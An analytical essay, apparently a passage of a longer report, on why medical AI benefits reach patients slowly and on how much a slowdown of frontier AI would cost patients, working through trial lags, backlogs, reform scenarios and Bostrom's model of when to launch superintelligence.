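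Liability is unsettled too. If the software gives a scan a low score and the only radiologist who reads it misses a cancer, a court might have to decide whether the hospital should have used a second reader. A radiologist interviewed by Healthcare in Europe (2026) wanted the law clarified.

Connecting the software to hospital computers also takes time. A year after the first region had started, the trial's organisers were still working on this in Norway's northern region with an imaging company, the region's IT provider and the cancer registry.

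The shortage of radiologists gives programmes a strong reason to adopt AI, but the shortage won't end quickly. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH but warned that the UK needs more radiologists now. Cutting screen reading by 44 percent reduces a radiologist's total workload by less than that, because the job also includes examining the women who come back for tests.

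Better AI would help with some of these obstacles. A more accurate model might convince doubters sooner, and a general model could write much of the code that connects hospital systems. Neither would settle who pays or who is liable.

### The 17-year figure

People who write about slow adoption often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. The number comes from Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who in 2000 added up estimates for successive steps. They allowed about a year and a half for publishing and indexing a study, six years for its results to reach reviews and textbooks, and nine more years for half of patients to benefit. They based the last estimate on nine procedures, including mammography, and assumed that use increases by the same amount each year.

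Their estimate of about 17 years starts when researchers submit their results to a journal, so it leaves out the research and the trials. Other researchers have also arrived at about 17 years, but Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant pointed out in 2011 that these estimates had different start and end points. Adding 17 years to a drug's decade of development could therefore count some of the same years twice.

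The figure is also not a fixed lag. Doctors no longer wait for textbooks, and Copenhagen adopted AI before the first trial results came out. If half of the women in European screening programmes had AI-supported readings by 2032, the lag from those results would be about nine years. Other programmes could take much longer.

### AI elsewhere in medicine

The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI medical devices by December 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Stanford HAI. Most entered the market through a route that requires the maker to show that a device is equivalent to an existing one, without a new clinical trial. Among devices authorised by the end of 2024 that had any clinical studies, only 2.4 percent had data from a randomised trial, so hospitals that want such evidence before they buy will often find none.

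Scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes, have spread faster than other AI tools. Stanford HAI reports that 63 percent of hospitals using Epic, a leading electronic patient record system, had adopted scribes. It also cites a claim by OpenEvidence, a search tool for medical research, that 40 percent of US doctors use it. Scribes spread without proof that they improve health, probably because they make doctors' work easier and a doctor can correct the notes.

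Estimates of the time AI scribes save vary widely. Doctors at one American hospital group reported 83 percent less effort in writing notes, while another group measured a 23 percent time saving. Reiter, in *AI for Healthcare*, cites a 2025 study in which the best scribe cut note-writing time by only 9.5 percent. For a doctor who spends a tenth of the day on notes, that is about 1 percent of the day. Reiter found nearly the same saving in 2022 with a much weaker model, and suspects that better models help little as long as doctors have to check every note.

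### Why high test scores change so little

In a test on difficult published cases, a Microsoft system using OpenAI's o3 model made the right diagnosis 85.5 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for doctors. But the doctors had to work without their usual tools, and somebody had already collected the relevant facts and written them up clearly. Real patients forget symptoms, and their records contain mistakes. Reiter describes a 2026 experiment in which language models answered medical questions well when they received the facts directly or talked to a simulated patient, but did poorly with real people.

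Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5 percent used real clinical data.

Even a correct AI diagnosis helps only some patients. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10 patients in every 100, and an AI model catches five of those mistakes. If the doctors accept its advice in three of the five cases, and the right treatment makes a difference in one of those three, then only one patient in 100 is better off. A trial would need about 36,000 patients to detect a fall in bad outcomes from 10 percent to 9 percent.

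So evidence of benefit is lacking partly because benefits often go unmeasured. Deaths have been measured for two systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Stanford HAI reports reductions of 18.7 percent with one and 17 percent with the other. Sepsis suits AI well because it needs treatment within hours and doctors already have antibiotics to give. But neither study was randomised. Patients whose doctors responded quickly to an alert may have differed from the rest, and care may have improved for other reasons, so the true effects could be smaller.

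### An AI assistant in Nairobi

One of the largest tests of a language model with real patients took place in Nairobi, Kenya. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) describes it as a randomised trial covering nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, gave some of its clinicians a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The tool checked the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking a possible serious mistake. Clinicians could ignore the advice.

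Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of the records. Penda and OpenAI reported in 2025 that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. OpenAI had an interest in a good result. The reviewers also saw only the records, so better notes could have made the care look better than it was.

The effect on patients was less clear. Among those with the tool, 3.8 percent later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which leaves little room for improvement.

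The speed of adoption is more impressive. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and clinicians in Nairobi were using it with patients by early 2025. Hardly any new drugs reach Kenyan clinics within a year of their launch in rich countries, and even COVID-19 vaccines were slow to reach the poorest countries. Software can also do more good where there are few specialists. Many poor districts have no radiologist, whereas in Sweden AI replaces the second of two who would otherwise read each mammogram.

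However, Penda's clinics already had computers, electronic records and trained staff. Reiter points out that a primary health centre in India needs different tools from an American research hospital, and that researchers prefer to work with the hospital. Mammography software cannot help a woman who lives far from a scanner or could not get surgery if it found a cancer. Cheap software therefore probably reaches some poor patients sooner than drugs do, but mainly those whose clinics already have the equipment to run it and the medicines to act on its advice.

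## What the cases have in common, and how each kind of lag passes on a delay

A different step delayed each of the seven cases. Some steps had a fixed lag, which stays the same however many products are waiting, and others had a capacity limit, which restricts how many products they can handle per year.

| Case | Limiting step | Kind of limit | What shortened it | Would better AI help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
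| AlphaFold | Finding out which proteins to target | Missing knowledge | Little so far | Perhaps, with more data from patients |
| Robotic laboratories | Running and fixing experiments; growing cells | Capacity limit; fixed lag for living cells | Robots | Yes, by needing fewer rounds |
| Rentosertib and zasocitinib | Recruiting and treating patients | Capacity limit, then fixed lag | An outcome visible in 16 weeks, for zasocitinib | A little, by matching patients to trials |
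| Osteoporosis drugs | Waiting for enough fractures | Fixed lag | Measuring bone density instead | Yes, if it finds drugs with much larger effects |
| KJ Muldoon's gene editor | Designing and testing the drug | Fixed lag | Earlier preparation and expanded access | Slightly, by predicting unwanted edits |
| Penicillin and COVID-19 vaccines | Building factories, then reaching patients | Capacity limit | Public money and better processes | Partly, by improving the processes |
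| AI reading of mammograms | Two years of follow-up, then payment, liability and computer systems | Fixed lag, then people's decisions | Tests on stored scans, in Copenhagen | Partly, by connecting the systems |

Better AI could help a little in every case, but usually not with the part that takes longest. It could find patients for rentosertib's trial, for example, but each would still need a year of treatment.

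Many steps combine fixed lags with capacity limits. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives examples from the laboratory. Researchers may need many months to breed mice with the right genes, and for some diseases they must then wait for the mice to grow old. Those lags are fixed, whereas the waiting lists for shared equipment are capacity limits that money could relax.

Two rows contain limits of neither kind. American insurers will not pay separately for mammogram software until the policy changes, which could take a month or a decade. AlphaFold's limit is a lack of knowledge about disease. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that molecular problems are the easiest for AI but the furthest from the diseases people want to cure. Cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia each result from a fault in a single molecule, but cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's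 do not.

### Which steps Dattani and Trefethen expect AI to speed up

Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen discussed a similar list of steps in *Will AI solve medicine?*, a 2025 episode of their podcast on medical innovation. They covered discovery, animal models, tests of benefit, tests of safety, manufacturing and delivery, funding, public trust and ambition.

They are most hopeful about discovery, including new uses for old drugs. In the 1990s, researchers testing xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease noticed that patients had fewer hallucinations. The drug also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so its developers shelved it. Other researchers later worked out what caused these side effects and paired xanomeline with a second drug that blocks its effects outside the brain. The combination won approval for schizophrenia in 2024. An AI model might find such leads much sooner if it could search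 old trial reports. Trefethen particularly likes this route because most old drugs are small molecules, which are cheap to make.

Trefethen thinks AI will have a harder time speeding up proof of safety than proof of benefit. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease might have to be taken every day for years, and it could start causing bleeding in the brain only after two years. He doubts that AI can remove the need for several years of safety data on such drugs, though someone he respects finds this view much too conservative. Dattani gives the example of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that chemists developed in 1958. After several European countries approved it, some patients developed a rare and deadly loss of white blood cells. The drug went on sale in the United States only in 1990, once there was a system of regular blood tests to catch the problem. In the seven cases, safety was rarely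 the slowest step, but safety problems ended the development of the osteoporosis drug odanacatib.

Dattani and Trefethen think people will have to do most of the work in the later steps. More than 10 percent of Egyptians once had hepatitis C, but Egypt brought the rate close to zero in a few years by screening people and giving them existing drugs. Other countries could do the same now, even if frontier AI slowed down.

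Even if AI persuades a health service that it should buy something, the service may not have the money. Some people in the AI industry nonetheless think AI will remove the political obstacles too. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, describes a dinner at which she told someone from an AI lab that regulation and trials would limit medicine more than ever in the age of AI. He replied that AI would soon be extremely persuasive, and already beat professional debaters on some benchmarks. Teslo draws a comparison with housing, where the technology to build better homes has existed for decades and prices have kept rising.

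Hassabis has said that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. Dattani and Trefethen both think it won't, although Trefethen is more hopeful than the average scientist about sudden progress in parts of the process. Their answer is about how much AI will achieve by a certain date, and leaves open how much patients would lose if the same AI arrived a few years later.

### A fixed lag passes on the whole delay

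Suppose an AI model would discover a cure this year, and the cure would save a million lives a year once everyone who needs it can get it. If a slowdown postpones the discovery by three years, the number of lives lost as a result depends on the *pass-through*, the share of a delay in AI that becomes a delay in treatment.

A fixed lag passes on 100 percent of any delay that comes before it. If testing starts three years late, a cure that needs 2 years of testing and approval arrives in year 5 instead of year 2, and one that needs 20 years arrives in year 23 instead of year 20. In both cases, patients wait three extra years and three million more people die.

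Slow uptake does not change this. Suppose use of the cure rises evenly over ten years until it reaches everyone. The table counts the lives saved in the 20 years after the cure would have gone on sale without a slowdown.

| | No slowdown | Three-year delay | Lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the cure at once | 20 million | 17 million | 3 million |
| Use rises over ten years | 15 million | 12 million | 3 million |

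Slow uptake costs five million lives in itself, but the delay costs three million in both rows. To see why, picture a graph of lives saved per year that rises to a plateau, and a copy of it shifted three years to the right. At every height the two curves are three years apart, so the area between them is three years times the height of the plateau. In symbols, if *u*(*t*) is the number of lives saved per year at time *t*, *P* the plateau and *D* the delay, then

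∫ [*u*(*t*) − *u*(*t* − *D*)] d*t* = *D* × *P*.

The shape of the curve doesn't matter, as long as use eventually reaches the same plateau and stays there.

This fails if something else replaces the cure on a date that the slowdown does not affect. For example, a better treatment might arrive five years after the cure would have gone on sale. With the slow uptake in the table, the cure would have saved 1.25 million lives by then if it came on time, or 0.2 million if it came three years late, so about one million lives are lost to the delay instead of three million. If the better treatment also depends on frontier AI, the slowdown postpones it too, and the loss is no longer reduced.

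A longer lag also gives other researchers more time to find a cure without the new AI. If they had a 5 percent chance each year of finding an equally good one, a three-year delay would cause about 2.5 million additional deaths on average with a 2-year lag, but only one million with a 20-year lag. This example probably fits diseases that many groups are already working on, but not diseases on which researchers have made no progress for decades.

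Discounting is another reason to give later losses less weight. At 3 percent a year, a loss that comes ten years later counts for about 26 percent less. Economists discount money partly because people can invest it. It's less clear that a death in 2046 matters less than one in 2036, and if they matter equally, this reduction doesn't apply to them.

*The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* (2018) applies the same arithmetic to real cancer drugs. For each of 27 trials in which a drug lengthened survival, it multiplies the gain in median survival by the number of patients who die of the disease each year. For the median drug, each year of earlier approval would have saved 79,920 years of life worldwide, so a three-year delay would lose about 240,000 years of life.

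That figure assumes that every dying patient in the world would have received the drug, which is far from true. *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs* (Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues, 2020) covers 12 cancer drugs in 28 European countries. Approval came an average of 242 days later than in the United States, and the time until patients could get the drugs varied widely between countries. If only a third of patients ever get a drug, the plateau is a third as high, and each year's delay does a third as much harm.

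*Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies* (2025) uses death rates instead. It estimates that men in five Latin American countries lost 114,477 years of life because new lung cancer drugs were approved late. Argentina lost almost as many years as Brazil, despite its much smaller population, because the drugs appeared to reduce deaths more there. The loss from a delay can therefore depend as much on the size of the benefit as on the number of patients.

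### A backlog can absorb the delay

Suppose that 300 equally good drug candidates are waiting for trials, and that hospitals can test 50 a year. If a slowdown stops new candidates from arriving for three years, hospitals test 150 of those already waiting. The number of trials per year does not fall, so nothing is lost and the pass-through is zero.

The same is true for a single candidate in a queue. Without a slowdown, it joins behind 300 others and starts its trial in year 6. If a slowdown delays it by three years, it joins behind only 150, so it still starts in year 6.

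The backlog protects patients from a pause only until it runs out, which would take six years with no new arrivals. A seven-year pause would therefore leave hospitals idle for a year, and 50 trials would be lost. The example assumes that at least 50 new candidates a year arrive after the pause. If fewer do, the smaller backlog will run out sooner than it would have without the pause, and trials will be lost then.

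The assumption that all the candidates are equally good is a more serious problem. Suppose 10 percent of the candidates already waiting would succeed, compared with 20 percent of those the new AI would find. Companies would test the new ones first, and 50 trials a year would produce ten approvals instead of five. A three-year pause would then mean 15 fewer approvals, even though hospitals stayed busy throughout.

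Nobody would put a cure that could save a million lives a year behind 300 ordinary candidates if they knew how good it was. In 2020, for example, regulators and hospitals gave COVID-19 vaccines priority over almost everything else. So a backlog absorbs most of the delay for average drugs but little of it for the best ones, unless nobody can recognise the best ones in advance. At present people often can't, as the high failure rate in Phase 2 shows.

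When the candidates are equally good, a backlog at one step is enough to keep an earlier delay from reaching patients. A drug might need two years in the laboratory, then wait for a trial centre, then spend seven years in trials. The laboratory and trial times are fixed, but the number of drugs that come out each year depends on how many the centres can take. As long as drugs are waiting for a centre, a pause in discovery makes no difference to patients.

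A capacity limit with no backlog passes on the whole delay, as a fixed lag does. If Insilico had found rentosertib three years later and recruited patients at the same rate, it would finish enrolling them three years later.

Evidence of backlogs is strongest in early research and weak for drugs ready for human trials. In early research, for example, AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, far more than laboratories can study, so a delay in producing another batch of similar quality would hardly matter.

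Steps with scheduled slots absorb most small delays, but on average they still pass on the full delay. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about AI in chip design, notes that producing a design faster may save no time if it would already have been ready before its review slot. Similarly, someone who leaves home ten minutes late for an hourly bus usually catches the same bus, but one time in six they miss it and lose an hour, so they lose ten minutes on average. A slowdown that affected many drugs would average out the same way, with most losing no time and a few losing a lot.

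### Reform during the delay

People could use a slowdown to make trials and approval faster. Suppose the lag is 10 years today, a slowdown postpones the discovery of a cure from year 0 to year 4, and reforms cut the lag to 8 years in the meantime. The cure then reaches patients in year 12 instead of year 10. They lose 2 years rather than 4, so the pass-through is 50 percent.

This assumes that the reforms would not have helped the cure if it had arrived on time. That is true of a reform that shortens only the early steps, which the cure would already have passed, but a reform that shortened the later steps would have helped it too. The table compares three reforms that take effect in year 4.

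| Reform | Arrival without the slowdown | Arrival with it | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts two years from the first four years of work | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 |
| Cuts the time for all remaining work by a fifth | Year 8.8 | Year 12 | 3.2 |
| Cuts two years from the final steps | Year 8 | Year 12 | 4 |

In the last row, the reform gets treatment to patients two years sooner whether or not there is a slowdown, and the slowdown still delays it by the full four years. The bone density surrogate comes closest to the first row. It makes a large difference to an osteoporosis trial that has not begun, but less to one that has already enrolled thousands of women. Faster FDA review belongs in the last row. Reform therefore reduces the delay a slowdown causes mainly when it changes how companies design and start trials.

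Lags can also get longer. *Treatment Access, Health Economics, and the Wave of a Magic Wand* (2022) reports that drugs took an average of eight years to get from discovery to approval in the 1960s and now take 12 to 15, mostly because of the time needed to set up and run trials. If that trend continued and affected only drugs that entered testing later, a four-year slowdown would delay treatments by four years plus another three to six months.

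The effect of a slowdown also depends on why the reform happens. If the FDA would have changed its rules anyway, the slowdown gives it time to do so before the cure arrives. But regulators may act only under pressure. In an essay in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), Epstein and Niazi cite the coming surge of AI-generated candidates as a reason for the FDA to modernise quickly. If those candidates came four years later, the reform might too, and the cure would then be delayed by the full four years.

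### AI that shortens testing

So far, we have assumed that the delayed AI only discovers the cure. More capable AI might also shorten testing, for example by finding surrogate endpoints or planning better trials. Suppose it cuts testing from 10 years to 4 and speeds up every part equally.

Drugs already in testing would then be delayed by less than the AI is, because work on them continues during the slowdown. A drug just starting testing takes 4 years if the AI is available now. If the AI arrives in 3 years instead, researchers will have done 30 percent of the work at the old speed by then, and the other 70 percent will take 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 years. The total is 5.8 years, so the 3-year slowdown delays the drug by 1.8 years.

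| Drug | Time to approval if the AI is available now | If it arrives in three years | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just starting its tests | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Five years of tests left at today's speed | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Two years left | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Discoverable only by the new AI | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

For the cure that saves a million lives a year, this means 1.8 million lives lost if it is just starting testing, and three million if researchers could not discover it without the new AI. There is no loss for a drug that researchers would have found without the AI and that enters testing after the AI has arrived.

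The smaller loss per drug could still add up to more harm, because the slowdown would delay every drug in testing at once. If testing takes ten years, that is about ten years' worth of drugs. A pure discovery tool would not affect drugs already in testing.

All of this depends on AI being able to speed up tests that have already begun. The title of Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* predicts otherwise. If AI only speeds up recruitment, it does nothing for a trial that has all its patients and is waiting for results. A slowdown would not delay a drug in such a trial, but only because AI would not have sped the trial up.

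The cut from 10 years to 4 is also much more plausible for some drugs than for others. Trefethen's best case is a drug that is very likely to work and whose side effects appear quickly. Its developer could test its safety in thousands of people without following them for years. A daily pill to prevent Alzheimer's disease is close to the opposite of this best case.

Some of the lost time might also make the later AI better. Teslo distinguishes between using trials to confirm that a drug works and using them to learn more about the disease. Trials would continue during a slowdown, so an AI model that arrived three years late could learn from three more years of results in people. If a lack of such data is what limits AI's predictions, the late model could cut testing to less than 4 years. Nobody knows how much less, and the reduction would depend on companies sharing their data.

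Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole economy. If AI would speed up the building of factories and clinics, slowing AI would delay treatments that need more of them, including some that researchers discovered long ago. Dattani and Trefethen agree that complicated treatments will need economic growth, because they require trained staff however cheap the drug becomes, but the argument adds little for an ordinary tablet.

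### The total benefit and the cost of a year

Long lags do reduce how much AI can help people alive now. Suppose the million-lives cure is for a disease of old age, and consider only the next 40 years.

| Lag from discovery to patients | Lives saved in 40 years without a slowdown | Lives lost to a three-year delay | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 38 million | 3 million | 8% |
| 20 years | 20 million | 3 million | 15% |
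| 38 years | 2 million | 2 million | 100% |

Lengthening the lag from 2 years to 20 almost halves the total benefit, but the benefit lost to the delay stays the same. That loss starts to fall only when the lag is so long that the cure barely arrives within the period.

People who argue about slowing AI often use evidence about one of these quantities to support a claim about the other. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives an example where AI makes one step 20 times faster, but the whole process becomes only about 1.23 times as fast because that step originally took just a fifth of the total time. Jones's model of research also gives an overall speed-up. Such results are good evidence that AI will achieve less than its performance on single tasks suggests. A year's delay does less harm if the total benefit is smaller because AI discovers fewer cures, but it may do just as much harm if the benefit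 is smaller only because each cure takes longer to reach patients.

If we count only people alive now, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in a model of when to build superintelligence, the patients' ages matter. People who will be 70 in 20 years are 50 today, so nearly everyone who would lose from a delay in the cure for old people is already alive. But if a treatment for newborn babies like KJ Muldoon reaches hospitals in ten years, none of the babies it treats then have been born yet. Postponing it to year 13 would do almost no harm to people now alive, apart from the parents, but just as many babies would die whether or not we count them.

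## Do bottlenecks make slowing frontier AI cheap?

Some people who want to slow AI argue that patients would lose little, because trials and factories hold up new treatments far more than a lack of ideas does. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The benefits of AI have to wait for slow later steps, such as trials, manufacturing and adoption.
2. More capable AI would not make those steps much faster.
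3. Existing AI can keep those steps busy during a slowdown.
4. So a slowdown would cost patients little.

Slowing frontier AI would lose little medical benefit only if the drugs that researchers test in the meantime are about as good as the ones stronger AI would have given them. People often skip this premise about existing AI, but slow trials alone aren't enough. If trials take a fixed amount of time, a drug discovered a year later also reaches patients a year later.

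### Do the benefits wait on slow steps?

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental work). In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she objects to AI companies justifying this race by promising to cure cancer. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. The published five-year survival rate for the disease was 20 percent when he fell ill and 21.9 percent fourteen years later.

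She argues that a lack of intelligence cannot explain this, because by some estimates medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020. Those estimates are weak evidence because they probably count something like papers or data. Anything that doubles every 73 days grows 32-fold in a year, and our understanding of cancer does not grow that fast. Her example is also one of the bleaker ones. The US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, though partly because fewer people smoke.

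Javorsky is more convincing about what happens after discovery. In an April 2026 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, she points out that AI can produce any number of molecules but no extra patients or tumour samples to test them on. People who catch COVID-19 show symptoms within about ten days, whereas most trials for cancer or Alzheimer's disease have to follow patients for five or six years. A good drug can also stall because it would earn too little. Many companies have found antibiotics that did well in trials but had little reason to pay for the final steps, because patients take antibiotics only briefly and doctors keep new ones in reserve.

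All this fits what happened with rentosertib and the osteoporosis drugs, and it is hard to dispute that the benefits of AI have to wait. But one of Javorsky's examples supports the other side. She says more than 90 percent of the treatments that work against cancer in mice fail in people. Those failures reflect a gap in knowledge that better AI might narrow.

### Could stronger AI remove the bottlenecks?

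The evidence that AI cannot speed up the slow steps comes from human scientists and existing models, but the dispute is about future models. These might find drugs with effects so large that a small trial could prove them, or surrogate endpoints that regulators could trust. They might learn from two rounds of animal experiments what now takes six. If Matthew Barnett and his colleagues are right about the world economy, future models might also build the factories. If AI could remove the bottlenecks in these ways, slowing it down would delay their removal and the benefits they hold up.

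Javorsky replies that biology, unlike physics or mathematics, has no complete set of rules for AI to reason from. She adds that even if graphics chips covered the whole Earth, nobody could use them to simulate one minute of a human body. That may be true of a simulation that follows every atom, but AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds.

Her better point is that nobody has data on disease in living people comparable to the large public archive AlphaFold learned from. Transformer gives the example of breast cancer, in which a tumour sends proteins through the blood that prepare other organs before it spreads. For now, researchers can study this properly only in living animals. The UK Biobank, which Javorsky considers a good example of what governments should fund, has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. No AI model could have shortened those 20 years,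 although a better one might learn more from the results.

Gary Marcus shares Javorsky's impatience with the industry. In *F Cancer*, he agrees with much of her essay and with the need for reform, but he thinks beating cancer will also take deeper forms of AI.

For at least the next several years, AI probably won't do much to speed up steps that consist of waiting, such as a two-year follow-up. It could do far more for steps that are slow because people know too little. Failed trials are the most expensive of these, and how much AI can reduce them depends on whether it can make up for missing data.

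### Can existing AI keep trials busy?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks people could get almost everything they want from AI without building superintelligence. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he sorts AI systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. He would forbid systems that rank high on all three and let companies keep developing everything else, which he calls Tool AI. He would allow a model that predicts protein shapes, which is very capable but narrow, and a general model that answers questions but takes no action on its own. He wants more care with systems that combine two of the properties.

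Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" this way, because people have barely started to use the AI they have. He argues that medicine already has biologists and chemists, who need powerful tools more than artificial colleagues. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

Existing tools could also help with some of the later steps. Javorsky mentions CAR T therapy, in which a laboratory alters a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. It costs more than $400,000, largely because laboratories have to make it separately for each patient. She thinks AI could help find cheaper ways to make it, so that more patients could have a treatment that already works.

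Aguirre is right that medicine hasn't caught up with existing AI. The effects of today's models have not yet appeared in Phase 3 results, and the models would still be available during a slowdown.

However, those models will help patients with or without a slowdown. A slowdown would delay the drugs that stronger models would have designed, and that delay would begin to affect patients only about ten years later. By then hardly anyone would connect the missing drugs with the slowdown, so the loss would be easy to overlook even if it were large.

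Even if existing drug candidates keep trials busy, a slowdown could still delay benefits if stronger AI would choose much better targets. There is room for improvement, since AI-derived drugs have so far passed Phase 2 at only about the ordinary rate. Aguirre and Javorsky could answer that stronger AI might choose no better, because researchers lack the patient data needed to do so. If so, existing candidates would be about as good as those from stronger AI, and a slowdown would delay few benefits until the existing ones ran out. Nobody has shown whether stronger AI would choose better targets.

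### Barnett's billion deaths

Matthew Barnett argues that if a pause delayed major medical discoveries by ten years, it could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people alive today. He thinks supporters of a pause have to weigh those deaths, and that many of them dismiss the deaths by pointing to the far larger number of people who might live in the distant future.

A billion deaths from a ten-year delay looks too high. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which comes to 620 million over ten years. Even a treatment that prevented every death and reached everyone immediately would not save a billion people by arriving ten years sooner. Yearly deaths will rise as the world's population ages, so the figure is less far-fetched if the treatments would have arrived several decades from now,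 but it still requires AI to prevent nearly all deaths. If the delayed discoveries prevented a tenth of them, a ten-year delay would lead to about 62 million additional deaths at today's rates.

Aguirre argues that people can wait until they know how to build superintelligence safely, and that almost everyone will still get the benefits. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so roughly 98 percent of the people now alive would still be alive after three years, and more than 90 percent after ten. These figures support his claim, but a ten-year wait would still include hundreds of millions of deaths.

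Neither number is enough to decide whether to wait, because that also depends on what waiting would achieve. If waiting lowered the chance that AI kills everyone, it could save more lives than would be lost to the delay, even counting only people alive today.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only people who already exist, and assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

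Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone as soon as somebody launches it. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a risk like that. In his more complicated models, safety research lowers the risk over time and people are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have. The best choice in these models is usually to launch at once or wait between a few months and a few years, unless the initial risk is very high. As far as he gives practical advice, it is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully.

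Bostrom's model rests on an oddly optimistic assumption about medicine, that the death rate drops at the moment of a successful launch. Elsewhere in the paper, he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach enough of the world. Superintelligence might get through those steps faster, but he doesn't say how, and it would start with the same hospitals and factories.

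### Adding a ten-year lag

Suppose, then, that the death rate stays where it is for ten years after the launch. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant risk of 1 in 40 a year, so the share of people who survive the lag is

*e*^(−10/40) = 0.7788.

On average, people live 8.85 years during the lag, counting those who die partway through. The 78 percent who survive it can expect another 1,400. Life expectancy after a successful launch is therefore

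8.85 + (0.7788 × 1,400) = 1,099 years,

and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,099, or 96.4 percent. Ten years of trials and manufacturing have lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which superintelligence raises life expectancy from 40 years to only 60. Without a lag, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. With the lag, life expectancy is 8.85 + (0.7788 × 60) = 55.6 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 28 percent.

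The lag removes 22 percent of the gain in both cases, because 22 percent of people die before the benefits arrive. The large gain shrinks from 1,360 extra years to 1,059, which is still far more than the 40 years that people put at risk. The small gain shrinks from 20 extra years to 15.6, and this loss matters because the gain was already smaller than the 40 years at risk. A lag alone would have to last about 169 years to lower the limit from 97 percent to 33 percent.

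The disputed length of trials therefore matters far less than whether AI would add 20 years to people's lives or 1,360. Trials of existing drugs provide almost no evidence about how many years AI would add.

### What a year's wait has to achieve

We can use the highest acceptable risk to decide whether to build superintelligence at all, but a slowdown is a choice about when to build it. The last column of the table therefore gives the average life expectancy that existing people would lose if a risk-free launch were delayed by one year.

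| Life expectancy with AI | Lag after launch | Highest acceptable risk | Lost to a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97.1% | 33.6 years |
| 1,400 years | 10 years | 96.4% | 26.2 years |
| 60 years | None | 33.3% | 5.9 months |
| 60 years | 10 years | 28.0% | 4.6 months |

Here too, the lag reduces the loss from a delay by 22 percent, while the size of the gain changes that loss 68-fold. The lag makes a delay somewhat less harmful to people alive today, but only because some of them would have died before the benefits came even without the delay.

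A delay can also make the launch safer. Suppose the risk of universal death is 20 percent now. In Bostrom's model, people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a one-year wait. To make up for that, the chance of a successful launch has to rise by about a fortieth, from 80 percent to 82, so the wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to 18 percent or less. Adding the ten-year lag barely changes this figure, because people have to live through the lag whether the launch comes now or next year. If AI gave people only 60 more years to live, cutting the risk by about a third of a percentage point would be enough.

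These figures overstate the harm of waiting. If everyone had a 1 in 40 chance of dying next year, about 200 million people would die, more than three times the real number. Bostrom's simplification gets people's average remaining lifespan right but has far too many people die early, because real deaths are concentrated among the old. With the real death rate of about 0.75 percent, a year's wait would need to cut the risk from AI by only about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 2. The difference shrinks for delays of several decades, because the people now alive would grow old.

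On the other hand, a pause might not end when it should, and for patients that risk may matter more than the pause's planned length. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban could slowly become permanent. Never launching would lose about 40 times as much benefit as launching a year late, so a 1 in 40 chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent would lose as much expected benefit as the year's delay itself.

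### Criticisms of the model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom one of the biggest influences on his views about AI but finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations and counts mainly how long and how well people live, when many people also care about what happens after they die. He suspects most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying for a chance to live to 1,000. He is also disturbed that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

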